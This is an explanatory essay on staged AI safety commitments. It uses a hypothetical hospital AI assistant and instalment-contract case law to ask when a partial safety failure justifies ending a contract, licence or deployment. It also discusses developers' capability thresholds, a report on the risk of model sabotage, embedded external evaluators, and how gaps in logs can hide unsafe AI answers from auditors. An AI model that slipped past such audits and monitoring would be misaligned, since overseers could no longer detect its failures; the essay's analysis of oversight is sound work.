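# Staged safety commitments in AI: when a partial failure justifies ending a deployment or licence

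## What are staged safety commitments, and what can be ended when one is missed?

Staged safety commitments are safety duties performed in parts, each due at a date, at a level of capability or at a step in a rollout. They are common in AI because models and their users change after the first test, and some faults only show up once thousands of people use the system. They appear in contracts for AI systems, licences to use AI models, permissions from regulators, and the policies that AI developers publish about their own most capable models. A partial failure happens when whoever owes the duties meets some and misses others. The other side then has to decide whether to end the arrangement, and what ending it can mean depends on the kind of arrangement.

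Suppose a hospital buys an AI assistant that reads patients' notes, drafts discharge letters and warns doctors about harmful drug interactions. The contract has four stages. In stage one, the supplier tests the assistant on old records. In stage two, one ward uses it and a doctor checks every letter. In stage three, six wards use it and doctors check a sample, and in stage four the whole hospital uses it. Lawyers call this an instalment contract, which is a single contract performed in parts that the customer accepts or pays for separately. The supplier passes the first two stages. In stage three, it reports every error within the agreed 72 hours, but an independent audit of the drug warnings, due on 30 June, has still not arrived in July. Six wards now rely on the assistant, and no patient is known to have been harmed.

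Without ending the contract, the hospital may be able to hold back the stage three payment or refuse to open stage four, depending on the contract's terms. It can also, without needing permission, have its doctors go back to checking every letter. It is much less clear whether the hospital can end the whole contract. The supplier will probably ask for time, and many contracts grant a cure period, a number of days to fix a breach before the other party may end the contract. If the assistant needs a public permission, a regulator, which is not a party to the contract, looks at whether the terms of that permission still hold. It might order the six wards to stop using the assistant even though the hospital and supplier are both happy to continue. The hospital might also end the contract when the regulator sees no ground to act.

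A fourth party is probably involved, the company whose model the assistant runs on. The supplier uses that model under a licence with its own safety terms. If the supplier breaks those terms, the model's owner may be able to cut off access, and the assistant would then stop working in all six wards even if the hospital wanted to keep it.

### What makes a duty fall due

The simplest trigger is a date. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, undertakes to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Anyone can check whether it has done so. But a date alone does not make an obligation. Anthropic also keeps a public roadmap of dated safety goals, which the policy describes as "not hard commitments". In May 2026 it moved the target for the first phase of some experimental security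 research from 15 May to 30 September, because it wanted the staff for other security work that it judged more useful. That may well have been the right decision, but the hospital's supplier could not have moved its 30 June date in this way without the hospital's agreement.

A duty tied to a rollout step must be met before the next step may begin. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages for the company's models (research, use by its own employees, release to outsiders) and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. This trigger is useful because a missed duty automatically stops the rollout, but it is much less useful for duties that fall due in the middle of a stage. The hospital's missing audit is one of these, because the six wards were already live by 30 June.

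The trigger most specific to AI is a level of capability. The duty falls due when a model becomes able to do something dangerous, so its date can't be fixed in advance. Developers usually write such duties as if-then commitments. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the standard form: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if necessary to put them in place. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy made up of such commitments for its most capable models.

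OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, sets two thresholds. A model at the "High" level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI commits not to deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk. A model at the "Critical" level could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal committee of safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that the company's Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding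 each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

The trouble with a capability trigger is that somebody has to measure it. A model that looks harmless in testing may show the dangerous skill under different prompts, after further training or with better tools, as Carnegie Endowment points out. The remedy it describes is a buffer, so that the duty falls due when tests suggest the threshold is near. Even that leaves a lot to judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic conceded that ruling out one of its thresholds, for automated AI research, was getting harder and called for more subjective assessments than it would like. (It responded by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model in question, although it had concluded that the model was below the threshold.)

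If the measurement is wrong, the duty never falls due and no one sees a missed deadline. Under a developer's own framework, the company that owes the duty also decides whether it has begun, even when the duty has a deadline. For example, Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that a model in internal use poses certain risks well beyond those it has already analysed in public, but the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination.

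### Four arrangements

The same safety duty can sit in four quite different legal settings.

| Arrangement | Who owes the duty | Who can enforce it | What they can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply contract | The supplier, to its customer | The customer, by negotiation or in court or arbitration | The contract for the future, or sometimes one stage of it |
| Model licence (a contractual licence: a rights holder's permission to use a model on stated terms) | The user of the model, to the rights holder | The rights holder | The permission to use the model, and access to it where the rights holder hosts it |
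| Regulatory permission (a regulatory licence: a public authority's permission to do something otherwise forbidden) | Whoever holds the permission, which may be the developer, the supplier or the hospital | The authority, usually subject to appeal | The permission, for a time or for good |
| Developer's public promise | The developer, to the public at large | Mostly the developer itself; outsiders only where a statute or contract gives them a hold | Often nothing; the developer may hold back its own model |

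Under a supply contract, the party that built the system owes a duty of safety to the party that uses it, while under a model licence the user owes that duty to the model's owner, typically by promising to avoid certain uses. The hospital's supplier is bound by both agreements, so a single lapse could put it in breach of both.

The bottom row is the weakest. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier safety frameworks differ substantially in scope, thresholds and enforceability, and that no standardised external audit exists to show whether developers comply. The developer can also change the promise. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework just as Astra neared the Critical threshold. The revision may make the rules stricter,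 but no outsider has to agree to it, whereas a supplier that wants to rewrite its safety duties needs its customer's signature.

Duties can move from one row to another. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 companies that followed Anthropic in adopting a framework, and traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act partly to those frameworks. SB 53 sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reporting. OpenAI (2026) has since published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that applies parts of its voluntary policy to the legal requirements in California and the EU. A customer can also write a developer's published framework into its own contract, which turns a public promise into a duty to that customer.

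### Promises and conditions

"The supplier will deliver an audit by 30 June" is a promise. If the supplier breaks it, the hospital has a claim, normally for money to cover its loss. The contract continues in the meantime.

A condition limits a permission, as in "The hospital may use the assistant in six wards only while a current audit is on file." If the audit lapses, so does the permission. Under a model licence, continued use can then turn a contract dispute into a claim for infringing the owner's rights. Under a regulatory licence, it can mean doing something the law forbids without a licence.

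This difference matters a lot for partial failures. The size of a claim for a broken promise depends on the loss, which in the hospital's case may be close to nothing, because nobody has been harmed and an audit does not cost much. Under a bare condition, the permission loses its basis whether the audit is one day late or never happens, so drafters often soften the condition with a notice requirement, a cure period or a rule that small departures do not count.

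The wording does not always settle whether a duty is a condition or a promise. Amazon writes in its framework that when a model has reached a critical threshold, "we will not deploy the model until we have implemented appropriate safeguards". This is worded as a condition, but in substance it is a promise to the public, because nobody outside Amazon granted the permission to deploy and so nobody outside can withdraw it. The promise is also narrower than it looks, since, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out, Amazon does not commit to pausing development, and "deployment" may not include use inside the company.

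English contract lawyers also use "condition" in a different sense, for a promise so important that any breach of it lets the other party end the contract. The hospital's lawyers would check whether the audit clause is a condition in this sense. If it is not, and the contract gives no express right to leave, the hospital has to show a breach serious enough to justify ending the contract, which English law calls a repudiatory breach. The comparable idea in American law is a material breach, a phrase that many written contracts also use, sometimes with their own definition.

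### Suspension, termination, revocation and recall

Suspension is a temporary stop. The agreement or permission still exists, and the duties under it normally continue, so a hospital that suspends stage three can still insist on its audit.

Termination ends a contract only for the future, so stages one and two stand and the hospital still owes whatever it owed for them. Termination also usually ends the supplier's remaining safety duties, which people tend to overlook. The audit will not take place, and unless the contract provides otherwise, the supplier need not tell the hospital about errors it discovers in August. That matters if the hospital has several hundred discharge letters on file that the assistant drafted in the spring.

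Revocation is the permanent withdrawal of a licence or permit by whoever granted it. An authority that relents may grant conditional reinstatement, which restores the permission but lets the authority withdraw it again if the holder does not keep stated commitments.

A recall withdraws the product itself, wherever it already is. If an assistant runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier need do little more than switch it off. If the hospital runs a copy on its own machines, somebody has to remove it there. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, a recall achieves almost nothing because the developer can't retrieve the copies. Carnegie Endowment notes that anyone who holds the weights may be able to undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Later termination or revocation therefore can't restore a safeguard that the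 developer skipped before an open release.

Developers also delay their own work. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January to improve security and alignment (roughly, how reliably the model behaves as its makers intend), and may wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. This resembles a suspension, except that the company both imposes and lifts it.

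### Why "partial" is the hard case

If the supplier had delivered nothing, the hospital would end the contract and few people would object. But after a partial failure, the hospital has a system that works at least in part and that people have come to depend on. If it ends the contract in July because the drug warnings might not catch enough mistakes, it loses warnings that may be catching some of them.

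Counting missed duties does not help much in judging how serious a failure is. The supplier can fairly point out that it met every duty but the audit. But an audit exists to find out whether the other safeguards work, even though it prevents no harm directly. Without it, the fact that no patient is known to have been harmed is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after the end of the three-month interval it had set. That was also one missed duty among many, but the company assessed the risk as minimal, and it is hard to imagine anyone ending a deployment or licence over it.

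Sometimes the parties cannot agree on whether there has been a failure. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents the arrangement as a pilot. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. One assessor, Apollo Research, gets a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi also allowed that the arrangement plausibly satisfies a different undertaking, the voluntary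 White House Accord, so the same facts may keep one promise and break another. Because OpenAI calls this a first phase, a defender can also say that the pledge is unfinished rather than broken. Almost anyone who owes a duty in stages can give that answer, and calling the work a "phase" does not set a date after which the answer is no longer good enough.

The scale of the failure and the chance of recurrence would help the hospital more than a tally. Scale covers how much of the arrangement the failure affects and how much harm it does or could do. Recurrence means another failure of the same kind, or from the same cause, before the arrangement runs out. An audit that is late because the auditor fell ill suggests a lower chance of recurrence than one that is late because the supplier saw a draft and did not like it. Courts were asking much the same two questions long before AI, in disputes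 over goods delivered in instalments.

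## When does one failed instalment justify ending a whole contract?

One failed instalment usually doesn't justify ending a whole contract. Under English law, a party can end the contract only if the failure goes to the root of the whole agreement. Otherwise it has to continue and claim damages for its loss. Judges assess how serious the failure is by comparing its size with the contract as a whole and asking how likely it is to happen again. They developed these tests in disputes over iron, steel and furniture stuffing, so the tests need some care when applied to something like a hospital's late safety audit.

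### From pig iron to the Sale of Goods Act

In Freeth v Burr (1874), a seller of pig iron was badly late with the first of two deliveries. The buyer refused to pay for that delivery, mistakenly believing it could withhold the price to offset its losses from the delay. The seller treated this refusal as the end of the contract and kept the remaining iron. Lord Coleridge asked whether the buyer's conduct showed an intention no longer to be bound by the contract. The court decided that it did not, since a buyer can be wrong about one payment and still want the rest of the iron.

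Ten years later the House of Lords faced a similar muddle in Mersey Steel v Naylor (1884). The buyer had ordered 5,000 tons of steel, to be delivered monthly. After some of it had arrived, a creditor petitioned to wind up the seller. The buyer's lawyers wrongly advised that it could not safely pay for the steel it had received without the court's permission, so it withheld payment but made clear that it wanted the contract to continue. Lord Selborne adopted Lord Coleridge's rule and found that the buyer's conduct was not a refusal to perform the contract, so the seller could not treat it as over.

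Section 31(2) of the UK Sale of Goods Act 1979, like the same subsection of the 1893 Act it replaced, covers goods delivered in stated instalments, each paid for separately. If the seller makes a defective delivery, or the buyer fails to accept or pay for an instalment, the contract's terms and the circumstances determine whether the breach justifies ending the whole contract or supports only a claim for compensation. *Discharging an Instalment Sale Contract for Breach* (1993), an article in a Singapore law journal, calls this "a very broad direction which is not very helpful in itself".

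The same article distinguishes refusing a faulty instalment from ending the whole contract, which an angry customer can easily confuse. A buyer may be free to refuse the faulty instalment and still have to accept later ones. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 8 Interactive flashcards of key cases* includes a dispute over motor horns in which the buyer accepted the first instalment, then found many of the later horns dented and badly polished. The Court of Appeal let the buyer reject the later instalments despite having kept the first. Similarly, the hospital could have good grounds to reject stage three but no right to end the contract.

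### The sixteenth load

The case that gave section 31(2) some content is *Maple Flock Co v Universal Furniture Products (Wembley) Ltd*. Maple had agreed to sell Universal 100 tons of rag flock, a stuffing made from shredded rags, at three loads a week. Each load weighed about a ton and a half, so the contract called for roughly 66 loads. Universal had taken 18 of them when an analysis of a sample from the 16th showed more than eight times as much chlorine as the government standard allowed. It refused to take any more. (The standard was a public-health measure, because chlorine was a sign of dirty rags, so the leading English case on instalments is itself about a failed safety test.)

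ICLR's *Maple Flock Company, Limited v. Universal Furniture Products (Wembley), Limited* (1934), the official law report, records that three judges heard the appeal in October 1933. Lord Hewart, who gave the judgment, named two chief considerations:

- the ratio, in quantity, of the breach to the contract as a whole
- how probable or improbable it is that the breach will be repeated

The bad load was about 1.5 per cent of the contract. The court noted that some twenty other loads, delivered before and after it, had been satisfactory, and concluded that the breach was isolated and unlikely to happen again. Universal therefore had no right to stop taking deliveries, and had itself broken the contract by refusing them.

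Maple Flock also moved the law away from Lord Coleridge's test, which was whether the defaulting party intended to abandon the contract. Lord Hewart thought the test would generally be how the default relates to the contract's whole purpose, whatever that party intended. A company that sincerely wants to deliver safe flock, or a safe assistant, can therefore still lose the contract if it plainly can't do so.

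The two factors do not cover everything. Lord Hewart accepted that the consequences of a single breach might be serious enough to justify ending a contract. He also relied on an earlier timber case, Millar's Karri v Weddel (1908), in which Bigham J explained that if the first bad delivery shows that the seller cannot or will not supply anything better, the buyer need not wait for further deliveries. For a safety duty, these qualifications may well matter more than the ratio. If one wrong drug warning killed a patient, it would be wrong to start by calculating what percentage of the warnings it was.

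### How much failure is enough?

A judgment on Indian Kanoon, a database of Indian case law, compares several older cases that give some sense of the range. In Simpson v Crippin (1873), the buyer failed to collect about 350 of the first 500 tons of coal, and the seller was not allowed to cancel. The shortfall was most of that instalment but only 4 to 6 per cent of the contract, which was for 6,000 to 8,000 tons. In Honck v Muller (1881), the buyer took none of the first of three monthly deliveries of iron, and the seller was allowed to cancel. Lord Bramwell remarked in that case that one-third was not a trifle. The Indian judge thought that a failure of half the total quantity might be very different from a breach in the first instalment alone.

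Munro v Meyer (1930) was close to that. The contract was for 1,500 tons of bone meal, and nearly half had arrived, adulterated with cocoa husks, before the buyer found out. According to ICLR's index entry, the seller did not know about the defect, and the contract treated each delivery as a separate contract. Wright J still held that the buyer did not have to risk more deliveries of the same kind. Three years later, as Lord Wright, he sat in Maple Flock and agreed that Universal had to take more flock. The two results are fairly consistent, because the size of the failure in Munro was also the best evidence that it would continue, whereas one bad load among twenty in Maple Flock was rather weak evidence about the next.

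Two later disputes show why these numbers don't establish a threshold between a twentieth and a third.

In Decro-Wall v Practitioners in Marketing (1971), an English distributor paid a French manufacturer between two and twenty days late on 26 occasions, and the manufacturer tried to end the arrangement. The Court of Appeal expected similar delays in future but found no repudiatory breach, because the contract did not make prompt payment essential and the delays did not go to its root.

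In the other dispute, Comfort Resources agreed in 2006 to supply sand to Alliance, a Singapore concrete maker, for a year. Alliance had to order at least 30,000 tonnes a month, but in the first five months it ordered about 83,000 tonnes instead of the minimum 150,000. It also paid its first three bills between 18 and 31 days late. Comfort stopped deliveries in July to force payment, and ended the contract in September with the bills for May and June still unpaid. Lai (2008), in *Comfort Resources Pte Ltd v Alliance Concrete Singapore Pte Ltd*, found for Comfort at trial. She applied the Maple Flock factors to the under-ordering and had very little doubt that Alliance would have continued it until the contract expired.

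Singapore's Court of Appeal reversed her decision. Phang (2009), in *Alliance Concrete Singapore Pte Ltd v Comfort Resources Pte Ltd*, agreed that Alliance had broken the contract but found no real evidence that the under-ordering had deprived Comfort of substantially the whole benefit. Unlike the first judge, he thought Alliance would have ordered its full quantity if Comfort had complained and given it the chance, because the market price of sand had risen from $14.25 a tonne in February to $15.83 in August, while Alliance's contract fixed its prices at $11 to $14.

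Both judges had the same order records. Lai expected the pattern to continue, while Phang asked what the other side had reason to do next and whether anyone had warned it. These Singapore decisions do not bind English courts, but Singapore's statute has the same wording as section 31(2), and Singapore judges rely heavily on English cases. The two decisions make it hard to believe that a bad record settles whether a breach will recur.

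The factors do not apply when no later instalments remain. In Additive Circuits v Wearnes Automation (1992), a seller promised 20,000 circuit boards in four equal instalments. It delivered the first two, fell 1,360 boards short on the third and failed to deliver the fourth on time. The seller argued that it had supplied 68.2 per cent of the order and was ready to send the rest. The court let the buyer cancel the missing boards because delivery on time was essential to the contract. *Discharging an Instalment Sale Contract for Breach* points out that the Maple Flock factors are for deciding whether a breach in one instalment releases the buyer from later ones, and here there were none. Likewise, if the hospital's supplier failed in stage four, there would be no later stages in which it might fail again.

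### Substantially the whole benefit

The instalment cases fall under a wider rule about ending contracts. Phang lists four situations in which one party may end a contract because of the other's breach. The contract may expressly give that right. The other party may renounce the contract by making clear that it will not perform. The broken term may be a condition in the strict English legal sense, so any breach is enough. If none of these applies, the innocent party may still end the contract if the breach deprives it of substantially the whole benefit it was supposed to get.

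That last test comes from Hongkong Fir Shipping v Kawasaki Kisen Kaisha (1962), which also concerned a safety duty. The owners hired out a ship for 24 months and promised that it was seaworthy. It had old engines and an incompetent engine-room crew, and was out of service for about twenty weeks of the first seven months. The Court of Appeal refused to treat seaworthiness as a condition, because a shipowner can break that promise with anything from a missing nail to a hull that will sink, and looked instead at the consequences of the breach. When the owners had repaired the ship and found competent engineers, 17 months of the hire remained, so the customers had not lost substantially the whole benefit of the contract and had no right to end it.

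Most safety duties in an AI contract probably resemble a shipowner's duty of seaworthiness, in that a breach can be trivial or serious. A promise to "keep adequate safeguards in place" can fail because of one badly worded refusal or because the safeguards were never switched on. Unless the contract says otherwise, a court is likely to ask how serious the breach was. The parties can make a safety duty strict by saying so. There is some force in the argument that safety duties should be strict even without such wording, but a rule that let any lapse end the contract would also let a customer use a trivial software fault to escape a bargain it had come to dislike.

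The phrase "substantially the whole" is less exact than it sounds. In Decro-Wall, Buckley LJ spoke only of losing "a substantial part" of the benefit, which is easier to prove. In *Eminence Property Developments Ltd v Kevin Christopher Heaney*, Etherton (2010) quotes Lord Wilberforce's answer in the shipping case The Nanfri, that the two versions apply one principle to different contracts and that the breach must go to the root of the contract in either case.

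The probability of repetition matters because much of an instalment contract's benefit is often still to come. Suppose Universal had known only that one of its first 18 loads was bad and had expected the same rate to continue. It would have predicted two or three more bad loads among the remaining 48, or about four out of 66 in total, which would be only a nuisance. If the analysis had instead shown that Maple's only supply of rags was contaminated, Universal would have expected to lose nearly all of the remaining benefit, even though the number of bad loads so far was the same. The court did not do this calculation, but its two factors work roughly this way.

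Under these rules, the hospital probably can't end its contract in July, because the assistant works and only the audit report is missing so far. The answer would change if the supplier announced that it would never commission an audit, since that could amount to renouncing an important part of the bargain. It might also change if the audit arrived and showed that the drug warnings did not work, because the hospital's complaint would then be about the warnings themselves.

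### Asking for an assurance instead

American law has a better rule for when nobody yet knows whether the failure will recur. It comes from section 2-612 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every US state has adopted for sales of goods. A buyer may reject an instalment if the defect substantially impairs the value of that instalment and the seller cannot cure it. The buyer may treat the whole contract as broken only if the default substantially impairs the value of the whole. Short of that, the buyer must accept a defective instalment if the seller gives adequate assurance that it will cure the defect.

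So far this resembles the English rule, but the Code's official comment treats recurrence differently. If a defect suggests that future deliveries will also be bad, the buyer cannot cancel for that reason alone, but can seek assurance under section 2-609. That section allows a party with reasonable grounds for insecurity to demand, in writing, adequate assurance that the other side will perform. While it waits, it may suspend its own performance where that is commercially reasonable. If it does not receive adequate assurance within a reasonable time, which cannot exceed 30 days, the failure counts as repudiation and it may end the contract.

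If this rule governed the hospital's contract, the hospital could write to the supplier on 8 July, ask where the audit was, and hold back the next payment. A signed engagement letter from the auditor with a delivery date in August might well be adequate, but an email promising that safety is a top priority probably would not be. If the supplier had sent nothing adequate by 7 August, the hospital could end the contract without having to prove that the first failure went to its root.

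An English hospital could send the same letter, but with much less effect. Phang quotes Chitty on Contracts, a standard practitioners' work, on later notices meant to make a deadline essential. One party can't turn an ordinary term into a condition by sending a letter. If the other side misses the new deadline, the customer has further evidence of a repudiatory breach, but must still show that the failure is serious enough to justify ending the contract.

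The American approach also has a weakness in the word "adequate", which leaves room for a nervous customer to demand more proof than the contract promised, or for a careless supplier to offer words instead of evidence. After a safety failure, it would make sense to expect evidence about the cause, such as a test result or a report from someone outside the supplier. Even so, a right to ask for assurance seems better suited to a late audit than a rule that makes the hospital guess, in July, how likely a judge will later think a recurrence was.

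Outside the sale of goods, American lawyers usually ask whether a breach is material. The best-known guide is section 241 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, a private body whose work courts often follow. It lists five considerations: how much of the expected benefit the injured party loses, how far money can make up for the loss, how much the party in breach would forfeit, how likely that party is to cure the failure, and whether it has acted in good faith. A material breach first lets the other party hold back its own performance, and releases that party for good only if the failure goes uncured for long enough.

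Forfeiture and good faith come from cases like one in Open Casebook's *6 Breach and Damages*, in which a builder fitted pipe from a different manufacturer than the contract required. The builder offered evidence that the pipe differed only in origin. The New York court held that an omission "both trivial and innocent" will sometimes call only for compensation. Innocence matters because a builder that hid the substitution might have done no more damage to the building, but would have given its customer good reason to doubt the rest of the work, such as the wiring.

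In safety disputes, the question of whether money is an adequate remedy should favour the customer. Much of the case for setting a high bar for termination is that money can compensate the customer while the contract continues. That is true of late payments and short deliveries of sand, but money compensates poorly for injury to a patient. Section 241 lets a judge consider this openly, whereas an English judge would have to consider it as part of deciding what the hospital was meant to get from the contract.

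### International rules and the question of trust

Under article 73 of the United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG), a fundamental breach in one instalment lets the other party end the contract for that instalment. If the failure also gives good grounds to expect a fundamental breach in later instalments, that party may end the contract for the future without sending a letter first, provided it acts within a reasonable time. A buyer may also undo earlier or later deliveries that it cannot use without the missing one, as when the third crate contains the parts that join the first two. Because the expected breach must be fundamental, Decro-Wall's habitual late payer would probably be safe from termination under the CISG too.

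The UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts, a non-binding set of rules that parties can choose for their contract, come closest to dealing with trust directly. Article 7.3.1 lets a party end a contract if the other party's non-performance is fundamental. The factors for deciding this include whether the failure was intentional or reckless, and whether it gives the injured party reason to believe that it can't rely on future performance. In an example from the official commentary, a principal may end an agency because the agent submitted false expense claims, even though the sums were insignificant.

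| Rule | Scale | Recurrence | Cure | Loss of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English law, including section 31(2) | Ratio of the breach to the whole contract; the breach must go to its root | One of the two chief factors | No general right to cure after a breach, though a repair can keep the loss below the threshold | Matters as evidence that the party will not or cannot perform |
| UCC 2-612 and 2-609 | Substantial impairment of the value of the whole contract | Grounds for demanding assurance; no adequate reply within 30 days at most is repudiation | Buyer must usually accept an instalment if the seller gives adequate assurance of cure | "Reasonable grounds for insecurity" open the way to a demand |
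| Restatement section 241 | Benefit lost, and whether money can replace it | Not listed separately; affects the expected benefit and the chance of cure | Likelihood of cure is a listed factor | Good faith and fair dealing are a listed factor |
| CISG article 73 | Fundamental breach of an instalment; other deliveries follow if they depend on it | Good grounds to expect a future fundamental breach allow ending for the future | Article 73 has no cure rule; other articles give the seller a limited right | Matters through the "good grounds" |
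| UNIDROIT article 7.3.1 | Substantial loss of what the party could expect | Reason to believe that future performance is unreliable | A separate article gives a right to cure | Same factor as recurrence, plus intentional or reckless failure |

The false expense claims show that even a small breach can seriously damage trust. Suppose the hospital's supplier delivered an audit on time but had quietly deleted one paragraph about a minor formatting fault. The hospital would no longer know whether to trust the stage one test results, which came from the same people. Under the UNIDROIT rule, it could cite that loss of trust directly as a ground for ending the contract. An English court could reach the same result, but it would have to base its decision on the likelihood of further breaches, and it might want evidence that the deletion was more than one employee's isolated lapse.

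### The risk of ending a contract wrongly

Phang describes termination as always legally "dangerous". A party that ends a contract without the right to do so is itself in breach, even if the other side breached first. Alliance had under-ordered from Comfort and paid late, and it owed damages for the under-ordering. Comfort also owed damages, because it had ended the contract without the right to do so.

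Comfort had also breached the contract earlier, when it stopped deliveries to put pressure on Alliance. The court held that late payment did not entitle it to suspend supply. English law gives no general right to suspend performance, although suspending may be the cautious choice in practice. A customer that withholds money, or a supplier that withholds the service, needs a term in the contract or some other legal ground.

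A party that ends a contract for the wrong reason can normally still defend its decision on any good ground that existed at the time, even one it didn't know about. If the hospital ended its contract over the late audit and then discovered that the supplier had invented the stage one test results, it could defend its decision by pointing to the invented results. Phang notes an exception for problems that the other side could have fixed if told about them, which was one reason why Comfort could not rely on the under-ordering. A hospital that notices a fixable fault but doesn't mention it may therefore be unable to rely on it later in court.

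But a mistaken attempt to end a contract is not always a repudiatory breach. Etherton considered a case in which a developer, Eminence, had agreed to sell 13 flats in Bristol to Kevin Heaney for £1.47 million. The property market fell, and Heaney did not complete the purchase on the due date, 4 December 2008. The next day Eminence gave him notice to complete within ten working days, by 19 December. Its solicitor miscounted, apparently by including the weekends, and on 17 December sent notices that Eminence was ending the contracts and keeping the deposits. Heaney's solicitors replied the following day. They claimed that Eminence had repudiated the contracts, and that Heaney accepted the repudiation, was free of his obligations and wanted his deposits back.

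The trial judge agreed with Heaney, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. Etherton asked whether a reasonable person in Heaney's position would have seen a clear intention to abandon the contracts altogether. The trial judge had called the miscount "screamingly obvious". Eminence plainly wanted the sales to go through because the contract prices were now above market value, and its solicitors had confirmed on 18 December that Heaney still had the full ten days.

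This offers little comfort to anyone about to shut down a live system. Etherton contrasts Eminence with the shipowners in The Nanfri, who were in dispute with their customers over deductions from the hire. The owners ordered the ships' masters to stop signing a kind of document that the customers needed to stay in business. They had taken legal advice in London and New York, but it was wrong, and the courts still found a repudiation. Later judges have tried to explain why an honest mistake excused some parties and not others. In a case about a paper mill, Christopher Clarke J suggested that the order in The Nanfri would at once have deprived the customers of nearly the whole benefit of the contract, whereas a mistaken notice may change nothing until somebody acts on it.

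If that explanation is right, it matters a great deal for hosted AI. If a supplier sends a termination letter two days early, it can withdraw the letter, and the assistant keeps working in the meantime. But a supplier that cuts off six wards at midnight, and turns out to have had no right to, looks much more like the shipowners. The hospital's position is somewhat easier because its doctors can go back to checking every letter without breaching anything.

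In several of these disputes, the party that ended the contract may also have had another reason to want out. The price of sand was rising when Comfort ended its contract, although its director denied that this had made her unhappy with the deal. Heaney's side accepted that he was pleased to have a way out. A high bar for termination protects people from partners who look for a breach once the market turns, and AI prices can move fast enough to make this tempting. But it also disadvantages a customer with a sincere fear that it can't yet prove.

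### From rag flock to hosted AI

Some of these rules apply directly to a hosted AI service. The English law of repudiatory breach extends beyond goods, and the cases above include a ship hire, a distribution deal and a sale of flats. The Restatement covers contracts of every kind. Its section 251 has its own version of the demand for assurance, which American courts have adopted less uniformly. The UNIDROIT Principles also cover services, if the parties have chosen to apply the Principles.

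Section 31(2), UCC 2-612 and CISG article 73 are about goods. A hospital that reaches an assistant over the internet receives no goods in the ordinary sense, and while courts have argued for decades about whether software counts, a hosted service is one of the weaker candidates. The CISG also excludes contracts in which the supplier's main job is to provide labour or services. That leaves these provisions as analogies. The analogy is a respectable one in English law, because section 31(2) grew out of the general law of contract in the first place, and *Discharging an Instalment Sale Contract for Breach* argues that the Maple Flock factors can apply to other contracts that divide into separate parts. An AI contract with four stages and four payments divides quite naturally. A flat monthly subscription does not, and a lawyer would have to argue about what the instalments are. (A written termination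 clause can make much of this argument unnecessary.)

Even where the law allows the comparison, an AI model differs from a delivery of rags. Universal could treat the loads as more or less separate, so twenty good ones were decent evidence about the next. The same model writes every discharge letter in the hospital, so a fault in one letter may be in all the others. The supplier can also replace the model overnight, which makes earlier good letters weaker evidence about later ones. And the hospital can't send back a letter once a patient's doctor has acted on it.

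Regulators, and members of the public who rely on a developer's safety framework, normally have no contract to end, so the two factors can help them think about a failure but carry no legal force. The ratio needs the most adjustment in any of these settings, because a missing safety audit can't be weighed like a load of flock, and the volume of service affected can be a poor guide to how much harm a failure could do.

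## How should the scale of an AI safety failure be measured?

The best measure of an AI safety failure is usually the harm it does or could do. The ratio in Maple Flock, the share of the contract that went wrong, can mislead badly here, because a fault in a few answers may injure more people than a fault in many.

Suppose a group of hospitals buys the assistant, which gives doctors one answer in each of 1,000,000 consultations, and two things go wrong. In failure A, the assistant gives 2,000 unsafe answers (0.2 per cent), and one in 100 of these causes a serious injury, so 20 patients are seriously injured. In failure B, the assistant fails to log 80,000 answers (8 per cent), although the contract requires it to log every one. The missing logs injure no one directly.

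A clearly does more harm, and a hospital that could prevent only one of the two would prevent A. But B is 40 times larger by volume, so on Maple Flock's ratio alone, A looks trivial and B fairly serious.

The share also depends on which consultations are counted. If all 2,000 unsafe answers concerned one blood thinner, and that drug came up in only 10,000 consultations, the assistant gave unsafe answers in 20 per cent of them. The supplier will prefer to quote the 0.2 per cent figure across all consultations. Both figures are correct, but a doctor who prescribes that drug needs the 20 per cent figure.

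### What missing logs can hide

B still matters because the hospitals need the logs to find failures like A. How much it matters depends on which logs are missing. If logs are missing at random, about 160 of the 2,000 unsafe answers go unrecorded, and the other 1,840 are enough for an auditor to find the problem.

But the gaps may well not be random. An overloaded server could lose records and cut the assistant off from the patient's list of medicines at the same time. In the worst case, all 2,000 unsafe answers are among the 80,000 whose records are missing. One in every 40 answers during those periods is then unsafe, but an auditor who reads all 920,000 surviving records finds no unsafe answers.

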